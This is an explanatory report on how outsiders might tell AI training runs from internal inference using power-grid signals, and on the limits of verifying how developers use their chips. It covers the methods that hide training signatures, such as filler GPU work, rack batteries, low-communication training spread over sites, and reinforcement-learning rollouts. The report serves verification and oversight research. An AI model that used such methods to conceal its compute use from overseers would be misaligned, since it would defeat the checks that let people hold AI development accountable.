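# Why internal AI inference is harder for outsiders to detect than frontier training runs

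## Training, inference and internal use: what an outsider is trying to tell apart

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and run their models on accelerators, chips designed for AI computation such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A large data centre holds many thousands of them. Developers use these chips to train new models, to answer customers' requests, and to run models internally for work such as writing code, carrying out experiments and testing other models. Governments and researchers increasingly want to know how developers split their chips between these uses, but most have no access to developers' records and must infer the split from outside.

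A large training run is fairly easy to detect, at least in principle, because it keeps thousands of chips working in sync. A developer's own use of a finished model is much harder to detect, partly for physical reasons and partly because of bookkeeping.

### What the chips do in training and in inference

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns input into output. A training run is a computation that sets or changes those parameters, and a frontier training run does this for one of the most capable models. Training repeats the same step many times. In each step, every accelerator passes its share of the data through the model to get predictions, then works backward to find how each parameter should change to improve them. The accelerators then combine their corrections over the fast links between them and update the parameters. Kimpson, Baker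 and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put the length of one step at about a second.

A training run is normally one job because no step can finish until the slowest GPU does. If some chips went ahead on their own, they would soon be correcting an outdated version of the model. A problem with one component can therefore slow the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues, drawing on earlier engineering studies, note that overheating GPUs or congested network links can cut throughput by tens of percent for periods ranging from tens of seconds to hours. Because the chips work in step, the run's power draw also rises and falls in a regular pattern. Developers can spread one run over several smaller clusters, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states might check each other's AI activity, describes this decentralised training as increasingly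 successful. But the clusters still have to reconcile their parameters from time to time, so the run remains a single job.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output, without changing its parameters. The model processes the prompt in a short burst, then generates the answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Serving software handles many requests together in a batch, and requests join and leave the batch at every step. A large model may need several accelerators to hold one copy, and those accelerators exchange data constantly. Separate copies don't need to communicate, so an operator can add capacity by loading the same parameters onto another server. The operator can repeat this thousands of times, in different buildings or countries, and if one copy fails the others keep running.

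### Internal inference, customer serving and rollouts

Inference divides further by who wants the output. Customer serving is inference that answers requests from a developer's customers, whether they type into a chatbot or send requests from their own software. Internal inference is inference the developer runs for its own purposes. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that developers publish how they divide their computing capacity, draws a similar line. Its internal inference category consists of evaluations (tests of what a model can do), internal coding agents (models that write and run code with some independence), and rollouts.

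Rollouts are hard to classify as either training or inference. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A rollout is the output the model generates during those attempts. Generating it is inference, with the same prompt processing and token-by-token output as a customer request, but its only purpose is to feed a training run. An outsider's estimate of how much training a developer does therefore depends on whether it includes rollouts.

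The phrase "internal deployment", common in the policy literature, means something slightly different from internal inference. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". This definition concerns who may use a model, whereas internal inference is a type of computation that also includes the developer's own staff using a model sold to the public. The distinction matters for detection because an exclusively internal model has no customer use that could be confused with internal use, although this helps outsiders only if they know the model exists.

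Stix and colleagues argue that the most advanced systems will first exist inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. A model that can do the work of AI researchers saves the developer its scarcest labour, and keeping it in-house denies competitors the same help. They also concede that there is little public information about how internal deployment works, so their argument is more a forecast from incentives than a description of practice. But some practice was already visible. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) pointed out that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in internal use before release.

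### What is running, and for whom

Someone looking at a working data centre from outside might want to know whether it is running training or inference, and whether that computation is for the developer or its customers. Either kind of computation can be for either group, so there are four possible combinations.

| | For the developer | For customers |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Frontier runs, smaller research runs | Adjusting a model on a customer's own data |
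| **Inference** | Coding agents, evaluations, rollouts | Chatbot answers, requests from customers' software |

Training and inference differ physically in ways that can be measured. Training chips work in step, unlike inference servers, and this difference can show up in electricity use and network traffic, though it may be faint or disguised.

Whether inference is internal or for customers depends mostly on who holds the account. If a customer and a staff engineer send the same request to the same model on the same server, the chips do the same arithmetic. Dean and Larsen's proposed log of a developer's workloads would record the same fields for both kinds of inference: the type of chip, the time window, the model, the amount of text, and a login or API key (a code that ties a request to an account) to identify the user. In their sample entries, the internal row differs from the customer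 rows in having a key marked as internal and in listing what looks like a preview of the next model. Both facts are recorded in the developer's database, but neither shows up in the building's heat or power use.

Even with the log, it can be unclear whom a computation is for. Dean and Larsen put customer conversations that the developer later trains on in a separate category, because the same computation serves the customer first and the developer later. They also have a separate category for the monitoring models a developer runs over customer traffic to catch misuse, because this work doesn't fit well as either customer use or the developer's own use.

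Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that "external deployment generates observable signals while internal deployment does not." They mean market signals, such as user reports, press coverage, outside researchers' tests and scrutiny by competitors, and in that sense the claim is largely right. Internal inference does produce physical signals, since it heats chips and draws power like any other computation, but heat and power alone do not show what the computation is for.

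### Why anyone would want to know

Regulation and public debate have mostly focused on model releases, but releases are becoming a poor guide to what a developer can do. Mills (2026) reported in the November Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, including whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

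The developers' own figures suggest that internal use is already heavy. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August 2026, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026). "Led" means that people give high-level instructions and supervise while the AI does most of the work, according to Yang Chen's report (2026) for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The share had been under 1% in February. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work Anthropic measured, but about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its main internal platform.

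OpenAI also reports heavy internal use. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. According to OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work*, median use of its coding agent among research staff was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. OpenAI measured all of this itself, and outsiders have no independent figures to compare.

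*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that stopping internal use of a model removes the risks that come from that use, although a thief could still steal the stored parameters. But if a government or an international treaty ordered a developer to stop using a certain model internally, nobody could check compliance without some way of seeing the use. A developer that obeyed might look much the same from outside as one that did not.

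On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2% as researchers found other uses for the chips. This offset about 85% of the drop, so the total for the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed. An outsider who could measure only the total would have missed the sharp change in OpenAI's work on its newest model.

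### Who is looking

An outsider here is anyone without access to the developer's logs and machines. Outsiders differ considerably in what they can see.

Public analysts have the least access and work from sources such as satellite images, building permits and company filings. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research group's publications, includes two examples from November 2026. One estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The other estimates that the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter. Such estimates can reveal a lot about how much capacity exists and where, but much less about what it is being used for at a given time.

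Suppliers know more, but each knows about only one thing. An electric utility has its meter readings, and a chipmaker knows what it sold and to whom. A cloud host, which rents out machines, knows how many accelerators an account is using and for how long. This is a useful clue because large training runs occupy thousands of chips for many days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of possible checks, notes that the clue loses its value between states, where there is in effect a single customer who can split a large workload into small, innocent-looking pieces. When a developer rents the machines, its staff and customers both reach the model through the developer's account, so the account doesn't show the host which of them is using it.

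Kwon and Casper found that, as of January 2026, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both required quarterly summaries of internal use from the developers they cover. Neither law provided for independent verification of the summaries or defined "extensively", a word on which the duties partly depend. A federal bill of September 2025 would have let officials request code, data and model parameters. They would still have needed to know which company to ask, and with a purely internal system they would have no reason to ask anyone. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

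Foreign states have strong motives to look and little reason to believe what they are told. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists sources they could use: satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, news reports, social media posts and information from firms that supply data centres with specialised components. These mainly help them find hidden data centres. Cameras, inspections and checks of a building's design would provide more information, but they need the host country's consent. Kimpson and colleagues propose a power meter for this kind of distrustful observer, clamped to a cable feeding the site and outside the operator's control.

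The last kind of observer is an auditor whom the developer lets in, and who is therefore no longer an outsider. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post that sets out the figures behind the 26% estimate, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. An auditor with that access can read the account field, which no meter records, and could check a developer's published breakdown of its computing. But the public may not see the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw a good deal of confidential material and could publish their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move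 faster.

Anthropic has called computing capacity "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That seems fair for total capacity, since chips are physical objects that somebody manufactures, ships and plugs in. But the developer keeps the primary record of how it divides that capacity between its customers and itself.

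## What a frontier training run looks like from outside

The accelerators in a frontier training run speed up and slow down together tens of thousands of times a day. The resulting swing in power is trivial for one chip but very large across a whole site. The electricity supply is therefore the natural place for outsiders to look for a run.

### One step of training, measured in watts

The computing part of each step is mostly multiplication of large matrices, which pushes an accelerator close to its maximum power. The accelerators then combine their corrections over the back-end network, the fast links between them. During this exchange, their arithmetic units are mostly idle and power falls. It stays low until the slowest accelerator has delivered its results, and then all of them start computing again at almost the same moment.

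Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, built a simple model of this cycle to study its effect on power grids. In their model, the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, depending on the workload, and computing takes up 55 to 80% of each cycle. Power drops by an average of 30% during the exchange. They also randomly vary the cycle rate by about 10% from one step to the next and the power level by about 5%, so the load resembles a slightly irregular square wave.

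Suppose a run uses 100,000 accelerators that together draw 100 MW while computing (1 kW each) and 70 MW while exchanging results. If each cycle lasts one second and 65% of it is spent computing, the chips draw about 90 MW on average, but their load swings by 30 MW every second for as long as the run lasts. By comparison, a fast gas turbine can change its output by perhaps 10 to 20 MW in a minute, according to *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford project to protect the grid from these swings.

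The swing is this large only because the chips work and pause at the same time. If the same 100,000 accelerators went through the same cycle at unrelated times, their changes in power would mostly cancel out, and their total power draw would rarely stray more than about 0.1 MW from its average. Synchronized swings grow in proportion to the number of chips, while unsynchronized ones grow only with its square root.

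Real runs don't all match the 30% figure. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a 50,000-GPU job that draws 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, a drop of 80%. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) includes a real load trace that moves between 50 and 100% of the site's rated load once a second. The size of the dip depends heavily on the software, and it is smaller when chips can keep computing while their results travel than when they have to wait.

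The timing of the swings also varies. Krajacic and colleagues report main swings anywhere from once per second to once every 20 seconds. In a trace that Jensen and colleagues used for testing, the deepest dips come about 22 seconds apart. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes exchanges that recur every 25 to 50 milliseconds, or 20 to 40 times a second. An outsider who looked only for swings about once per second could miss some runs.

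### Signs that last for weeks

An ordinary electricity meter can pick up other, slower signs of a run. Mughees and colleagues describe training jobs that hold thousands of accelerators at or near full power for several days to several months. Averaging over an hour smooths out the one-second dips, so the site's power draw looks high and nearly flat, like that of a large factory running around the clock.

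Frontier training runs have traditionally taken place at a single site, because the chips must exchange results every second and the very fast connections this requires are much cheaper and easier to build within a campus than between cities. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, and newer clusters are several times larger. A site of this size needs a substation, a large grid connection and extensive cooling, all of which are hard to hide.

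Because the whole site works on one job, it also stops all at once. Developers regularly pause a run to save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) so that they don't lose weeks of work if something fails, and faults and restarts interrupt the run too. Jensen and colleagues say that these events come every few minutes, often unpredictably, and that a large cluster's power draw can fall by 80 to 95% in a fraction of a second. The start and end of the run are even bigger events, and an outsider with a good record of the site's power use could in principle date them.

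Steel mills with electric arc furnaces, smelters and particle accelerators have also produced large pulsating loads for decades. But grid operators know which facility is at each connection, so a pulsating load at a known AI data centre has fewer possible explanations.

### What grid operators have recorded

The best evidence that these swings reach the outside world comes from people who worry about them for reasons other than detecting training runs. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued an alert that named AI training and arc furnaces as the loads most likely to force oscillations onto the transmission system. Ko and Zhu cite grid monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz (one cycle per second), the frequency their model gives for the training cycle. According to Oracle's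 *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, swings at the company's own sites can reach tens or even hundreds of megawatts, and the pattern appears at the rack, then across the data centre, and eventually at the utility connection.

However, one well-documented oscillation from a data centre had little to do with the training cycle. Mughees and colleagues describe a 2025 investigation by the utility Dominion Energy into an oscillation of about 14.7 Hz in Northern Virginia. Flicker appeared at three nearby substations one night, and the oscillation lasted almost two hours. Dominion traced it to a single campus. Its frequency matched the control circuits of backup power supplies and rectifiers, which turn the grid's alternating current into direct current. The likely cause was an interaction between this equipment and a weak stretch of grid, so a campus running no training might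 have produced the same oscillation.

The largest data-centre disturbances on record had a different cause. In July 2026 a transmission line fault in the same region led data centres to switch more than 3 GW of load to backup supplies within a short time. An observer can learn a good deal about protection settings from such an event, but nothing about what the chips were computing.

Attributing a signal to a particular facility is also difficult. Operators can record the waveform where a site joins the grid, but Mughees and colleagues say that operators can't in general tell which of several neighbouring facilities contributes most. Krajacic and colleagues consider this less of a problem because the locations of large AI data centres are already known. Both can be right, because known locations narrow the search but several candidate sites may share a substation.

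Much of the remaining evidence comes from simulations. Ko and Zhu tested their model on two standard computer models of North American grids, and they note that measurements from the newest generation of data centres aren't public. They show that a training run of a given size could disturb a grid, which is weaker evidence than a record of a run doing so.

### Operators are smoothing the swings away

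Even where the one-second swing does reach the grid, it may not for much longer, because data-centre operators have strong reasons to remove it. Fast swings can damage transformers and generators, and some projects have failed to get permission because training could destabilise the grid.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data centre with about 83,000 GPUs in five buildings. When most of the GPUs work on one training job, their power swings add up across the site. To offset these swings, Meta ran a second program on every GPU to do pointless arithmetic whenever the training job left the chip idle. The engineers first considered switching this program on only when needed, but that would have required large changes to the training software, and their power sensors were too slow to trigger it, so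 they left it on all the time.

The filler program works only on data held in the chip's registers, its smallest and fastest memory, so it doesn't compete for the memory that training needs. It can draw nearly 800 W on its own. It times its own instructions, and if they take longer than usual, the training job must need the same circuits, so the filler program yields. On a region-scale training cluster, the program eliminated the pulses from training and reduced performance by less than 3%. An engineer can turn it on with a single setting.

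Oracle does something similar with a faster trigger. It repeatedly sends a tiny task to each GPU and measures how long the task takes. A short time means the chip is idle and a long one means it is busy, so the filler work can start or stop within about five milliseconds. Oracle has demonstrated this on a synthetic workload and says the effect on training is negligible.

EasyRider doesn't rely on the software. Jensen and colleagues put a filter and a battery between the rack and the building's power supply. When the rack's power drops, the battery charges from the grid, and when the rack's power jumps, the battery covers the difference while the grid supply catches up. They limited changes in the power drawn from the grid to 10% of the rack's rated power per second.

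By their formulas, the battery at that setting cuts a once-per-second swing to roughly a sixtieth of its size, so the 30 MW swing in the example above would shrink to about 0.5 MW. So far they have tested only a 10 kW prototype, on a scaled trace from a real cluster and on a trace from a two-GPU server. They put the cost at less than 1.25% of the price of a modern rack. A 0.5 MW ripple is still regular, and Kimpson and colleagues designed their detector to find the training cycle at a meter even when it is faint. Filler work like Meta's may leave less of that cycle to detect.

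Smoothing does not hide the slower signs. With the gaps filled, the 100,000-accelerator site draws close to 100 MW all the time instead of 90 MW on average, so its line on an hourly chart gets higher and flatter. But a flat line is much less specific to training, because any site that keeps its chips busy will have one.

### Spreading a run over several sites

Smoothing leaves the run in one building, which an outsider can still identify. Low-communication training makes it easier to spread the run across several sites. Methods such as DiLoCo and SparseLoCo give each group of accelerators its own copy of the model. Each group trains its copy independently for many steps, and then the groups merge their changes.

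Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, shows how much this can reduce communication. Its developers used SparseLoCo to train about 20 copies of the model, which synchronised every 30 steps. Each copy compressed its changes by a factor of 146, from 288 GB as the usual 32-bit numbers to about 2 GB. It therefore sent over 4,000 times less data than if it had exchanged uncompressed changes after every step. With the same method, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 27 GB per exchange, which a 100-gigabit line between cities could carry in a few seconds.

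Spreading a run this way reduces the power swing at each grid connection. If the developer divides the 100,000 accelerators into 20 groups of 5,000 at different sites, chips within a group still compute and pause together, but each site's power draw swings by only 1.5 MW. Each site needs only about 5 MW for its chips, which is unremarkable for a data centre. The groups also drift out of step because they don't wait for each other between merges.

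There is little evidence that this works at the frontier. Covenant-72B is roughly as capable as Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, and nobody has published a comparison with the same model trained in the ordinary way, so the loss in quality is unknown. Twenty copies is also far fewer than a frontier run split up by rack would need. A developer with no reason to hide would probably train on a few large campuses joined by fast private lines, which keeps most of the benefit of scale.

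Scattered sites may also be partly detectable from their effects on the grid. In Ko and Zhu's simulations, spreading data centres across a region sometimes made oscillations worse, because loads in more places could excite more of the grid's natural frequencies. Krajacic and colleagues found that the power swings of two sites can reinforce or partly cancel each other, depending on their timing. But an engineer would first have to suspect that the sites were working on the same job.

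### Reinforcement learning looks less like training

The signs described so far come mainly from pretraining, when a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. This second stage now contributes much of models' capability.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports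 a wider gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. The general pattern, that models with similar pretraining loss can differ in capability, is clear enough, but the exact numbers deserve some caution because the companies measure loss on different data and the index scores came from tests with different settings.

Rollouts matter to an outsider observing a training run because they make up much of the computation in reinforcement learning. Generating a rollout takes fewer arithmetic operations than training on it, since there is no backward pass. But the model generates text one token at a time, and reading its parameters from memory slows it down more than the arithmetic does. Rollouts can therefore occupy more chips, for longer, than you would expect from their share of the operations.

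The chips that generate rollouts work like inference servers, with each copy of the model running at its own pace. Only the accelerators that update the parameters run in a synchronized one-second cycle. If two thirds of the 100,000 accelerators generated rollouts and one third did the updates, the power swing would fall from 30 MW to about 10 MW before any smoothing. The two groups don't have to share a building, because the updating group only needs to receive finished text and occasionally send out new parameters.

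Kaplan argued against limits based on pretraining alone, partly because they could push developers toward heavier and potentially less safe reinforcement learning. Such limits would also make verification harder, because they would move computation from the kind of training that is easiest to see from outside to a kind that resembles inference.

### Noticing a run and measuring it

Outsiders need only one reliable sign to tell that a training run is under way, but estimating its size requires figures for several quantities, which they have mostly had to guess.

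Training runs are usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations they use. Radar Digital reports Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, and he wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes his post as saying that in many cases the models used "considerably less", and passes on a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, not all, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the thread who estimates training runs from public information, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably used more than 10^26.

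If an accelerator draws 1 kW and performs 10^15 useful operations per second, a training run of 10^26 operations needs 10^11 chip-seconds. That takes under twelve days on 100,000 accelerators. On 10,000 it takes just under four months, with a load of 10 MW and a swing of about 3 MW. Either way the chips use about 28 GWh, which a site with a gigawatt of chips would use in a little over a day. Meta's 150 MW cluster is part of a planned 1 GW build-out, so a run of this size could pass as one job among many at the largest sites. Forecasts had pointed to much larger runs, and Ko and Zhu cite one in which a single frontier run draws 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Runs that big may still come, but the models of 2026 were evidently trained without them.

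Even a perfect electricity reading would leave the size of a run uncertain. Ardestani and colleagues found that Nvidia's newer GB200 does about twice as much work per watt as the H100. Chips also usually do about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4, according to Nesov. An outsider who got both the chip and the number format wrong could be off by a factor of four or more, and would still need to work out how much of the site's load belonged to the run. Filler work adds a smaller error because it uses power without doing any training.

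Before Kaplan's post, Nesov had guessed that training Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, roughly what 50,000 H100s would supply. Nesov based this partly on what it should cost to run the models for customers. After the post, Nesov cut the hardware estimate to about 25,000 H100s and changed several assumptions to fit, including the number format and the size of the models.

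backslashN considers this very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because a smaller run is easier to hide in an unmonitored cluster. Nesov replied that it depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. By Nesov's estimate, training a model equal to one of Anthropic's strongest would still take about 10^26 operations with the latest improvements in training methods. A covert project would need a lot of chips for that, although many companies and states could obtain them.

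Nesov's reading of the published loss records also suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes continue training older base models instead of starting new ones. If so, some runs no longer have a clear beginning and end. The load of such a run would start, pause and resume among other jobs, and an outsider could tell when the pauses happened without knowing that they belonged to one model.

### Has anyone outside identified a run?

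Well-documented public cases of an outsider identifying a particular training run from physical evidence alone are hard to find. Utilities and intelligence agencies may have done it privately, and they'd have little reason to publish. Dominion's engineers identified a campus, and analysts at Epoch AI can estimate a site's capacity from satellite images and other records, but neither result identifies a model or shows when its training began.

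Most public information about specific runs comes from developers. Meta disclosed the 16,000 GPUs behind Llama 3, and Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 operations. Researchers who study training power also depend on developers, but Jensen and colleagues note that developers don't generally publish power traces from frontier runs. Jensen's team had to test its hardware on a scaled trace from someone else's paper. Without traces from known runs, an outsider has little to compare a suspicious power trace with.

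In late November 2026, according to Faisal, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI systems improving themselves. To confirm the delay from physical evidence, an outsider would have to show that no large synchronised job began at any of Anthropic's sites, including rented ones, while other work continued on the same chips.

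## What inference looks like from outside

An accelerator answering requests can draw nearly as much power as one in a training run, and its power draw also fluctuates. Training chips pause together because each step needs every chip's result. Chips serving requests speed up and slow down at different times, as requests arrive and finish, so most of these changes cancel out across a large site.

### One request, from prompt to answer

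A chip's power rises sharply while the model processes the prompt, a phase called prefill, because the model can work on all the prompt's tokens at once and keep the arithmetic units busy. Power falls while the model generates the answer, a phase called decode, because the arithmetic units spend much of that time waiting for memory. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts GPU power at 80 to 90% of its rated maximum during prefill and 40 to 60% during decode.

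Requests join and leave the batch between steps, so a chip may be processing one person's prompt while it generates answers to dozens of others. *Analytical Power-Aware Provisioning for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated AI Inference* (2026) calls this method continuous batching.

Wilkins and colleagues recorded power draw while a small language model on an H100 received one request every four seconds on average. Power jumped when a request arrived, stayed on a plateau while the model wrote the answer, then dropped. Across a wider set of models and GPUs, they needed 8 to 12 power levels to describe each setup, whereas the training cycle has roughly two.

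Decode has a rhythm, because each step normally adds one token to every answer in the batch. A service that gives each user 20 to 60 tokens a second therefore takes about 20 to 60 steps a second. But the batch keeps changing, and so do the time and power each step needs. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that decode has no characteristic frequency, and they model it as broadband noise. Prefill adds bursts at random moments, because users send their requests independently. Mughees and colleagues point out that even the operator doesn't know how much energy a request will take until the answer is complete.

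Long prompts cause the steepest jumps in power draw. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) reports single-GPU tests in which the serving software split long prompts into chunks and interleaved them with other work. Power rose much more gradually, but its peak hardly changed. Operators have adopted this kind of scheduling because it keeps long prompts from stalling other users' answers, and the smoother load is a side effect.

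### Why many copies look smooth

Suppose a site runs N copies of a model, and each copy's power fluctuates around its average with standard deviation σ. If all the copies rise and fall together, the site's total power fluctuates by N × σ. If the copies are independent, some are above their average while others are below it, so their fluctuations partly cancel. Their variances add up to N × σ², and the total fluctuates by only √N × σ.

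The 100 MW site from the previous section has 100,000 accelerators of 1 kW each. If every copy of the model occupies eight of them, there are 12,500 independent groups. In Kimpson and colleagues' model of inference, the fluctuation is 40% of peak power, or 3.2 kW per group. Because the groups are independent, their combined fluctuation grows with the square root of their number, which is about 112, so the whole site fluctuates by about 0.36 MW.

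On the same chips, the training cycle swings by 30 MW, drawing 10.5 MW more than its average 65% of the time and 19.5 MW less the other 35%. Its root-mean-square fluctuation is about 14 MW, roughly 40 times that of inference. It is also concentrated near one frequency, while the fluctuation from inference is spread over many.

Kimpson and colleagues chose the 3.2 kW figure rather than measuring it, and set it high so that inference would be a hard case for their detector. As a rough check, a single server's power over a day varied by 58% of its average in Wilkins and colleagues' simulation of a data hall. For a group that averages 4 kW, that would be 2.3 kW, and the site total would fall to about 0.26 MW. The exact figure for each group therefore doesn't matter much.

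Independence between groups matters far more. If every pair of groups had a correlation of just 0.01, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means lockstep, the site would fluctuate by about 4 MW instead of 0.36 MW. The effect is large because 12,500 groups form 78 million pairs, and each pair adds a little. Wilkins and colleagues expect AI agents to introduce some correlation, since one finished answer can trigger several new requests at once. These bursts would make the load fluctuate more, but not in a regular pattern unless they came at regular intervals.

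### What researchers have measured

Published measurements at fine time resolution come mostly from single servers or small clusters. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), Vercellino, Willard and colleagues recorded power every 0.1 seconds on servers with four H100s each. They fine-tuned a language model on 2 to 16 servers and trained an image generator on 1 to 16. In both cases, power fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected when chips work in step.

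They then ran Llama 3 70B on one server as a live service. Power rose with the number of requests and levelled off at about 2.8 kW, out of a rated 3.5 kW, at 25 prompts per second. It also dropped suddenly at times, and with only one server, nothing offset those drops.

In online notes comparing training and inference, Lockwood quotes a Microsoft study of larger clusters, *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*. The study found that a training cluster's power use could change within two seconds by up to 37.5% of the power capacity provided for it, compared with at most 9% for inference. It also found that prefill spikes on different servers were uncorrelated.

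The 9% and 0.36 MW figures agree if Microsoft's cluster had roughly a few hundred groups. Nine percent of 100 MW would be 9 MW, but 9% is the largest change rather than a typical one, and small clusters fluctuate more in proportion to their size. By the square-root rule, a cluster of a few hundred groups would occasionally change by about 9%.

Wilkins and colleagues simulated how power draw smooths out across a hall of 240 servers, using power patterns learned from real GPUs and Microsoft's published record of requests to a coding service. Variation in power draw, relative to the average, fell from 58% for one server to 13% for the whole site. If the servers had been fully independent, it would have fallen to about 4%. Most of the remaining variation probably comes from the rise and fall of demand over the day, which all the servers share.

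### A hill every day

The daily cycle is the clearest large-scale pattern in customer serving. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a 1 MW inference data centre minute by minute for a year, using request patterns from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Demand climbed after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends. In Wilkins and colleagues' simulated hall, power peaked in the afternoon at 0.75 MW, and its steepest climb was 0.11 MW in 15 minutes. Neither result is a meter reading from a real site, and Vercellino's one-minute steps are too coarse to show second-by-second ripple.

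An hourly chart of a site serving customers should therefore show a peak each day, while a training run's is nearly flat. Several things can make this difference less clear. When Vercellino and colleagues raised average utilisation to 80%, the servers were often full and the daily peak flattened. They also used records from Shanghai AI Lab to simulate a 10 MW site running many smaller training jobs, which also had a daily pattern because people tend to submit jobs during the day.

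Internal inference need not vary as much with the time of day. A coding assistant that waits for an engineer's next question will be idle at night, but an agent with a long task can keep working until morning. A developer with enough of these agents could keep a site's load from dropping overnight, and its hourly pattern would then look more like a training run's.

### Where a copy can run

A training run needs a very large number of chips close together, or special methods for spreading it out. A copy of a finished model needs only enough chips to hold its parameters and answer at a reasonable speed. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on racks of 72 linked GPUs. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 0.8 TB, or about 4% of the roughly 20.7 TB of fast memory in a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The rest can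 hold data for requests in progress. The parameters of a model ten times larger would fill less than half of the rack's fast memory.

Operators often spread a copy of a model more widely than this for speed, or add separate servers to process prompts, but a few racks are enough. A rack of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips draws 190 to 230 kW, according to Mughees and colleagues. Nvidia lists 1.18 million tokens a second for one such rack running the older DeepSeek R1 model. A developer can therefore run a useful amount of inference in a small part of an ordinary data centre.

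*From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026), a paper on planning data centres and power grids together, estimates that training takes place at a few dozen sites and inference at hundreds. It describes typical inference sites as drawing 10 to 30 MW and being located in shared commercial data centres. These sites connect to local distribution lines instead of the high-voltage transmission network, so to a utility they look like a commercial building or a light industrial customer. However, the paper's comparison table also allows for inference sites of hundreds of megawatts.

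Bashir and colleagues outline three possibilities for where inference will run. It could move close to users, stay on training campuses because the data is there, or do some of both, which they think is most likely. Distance matters less for internal inference, because an agent working for hours can tolerate a slower connection than someone waiting for a chatbot. A developer could therefore run such work almost anywhere it has spare chips, including on the machines that serve its customers.

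This spread makes an outsider's search much harder. The search for a frontier training run can start with a short list of campuses that have enough power, but a particular model could be in use at any of hundreds of sites, and a site's size would rule out very few of them.

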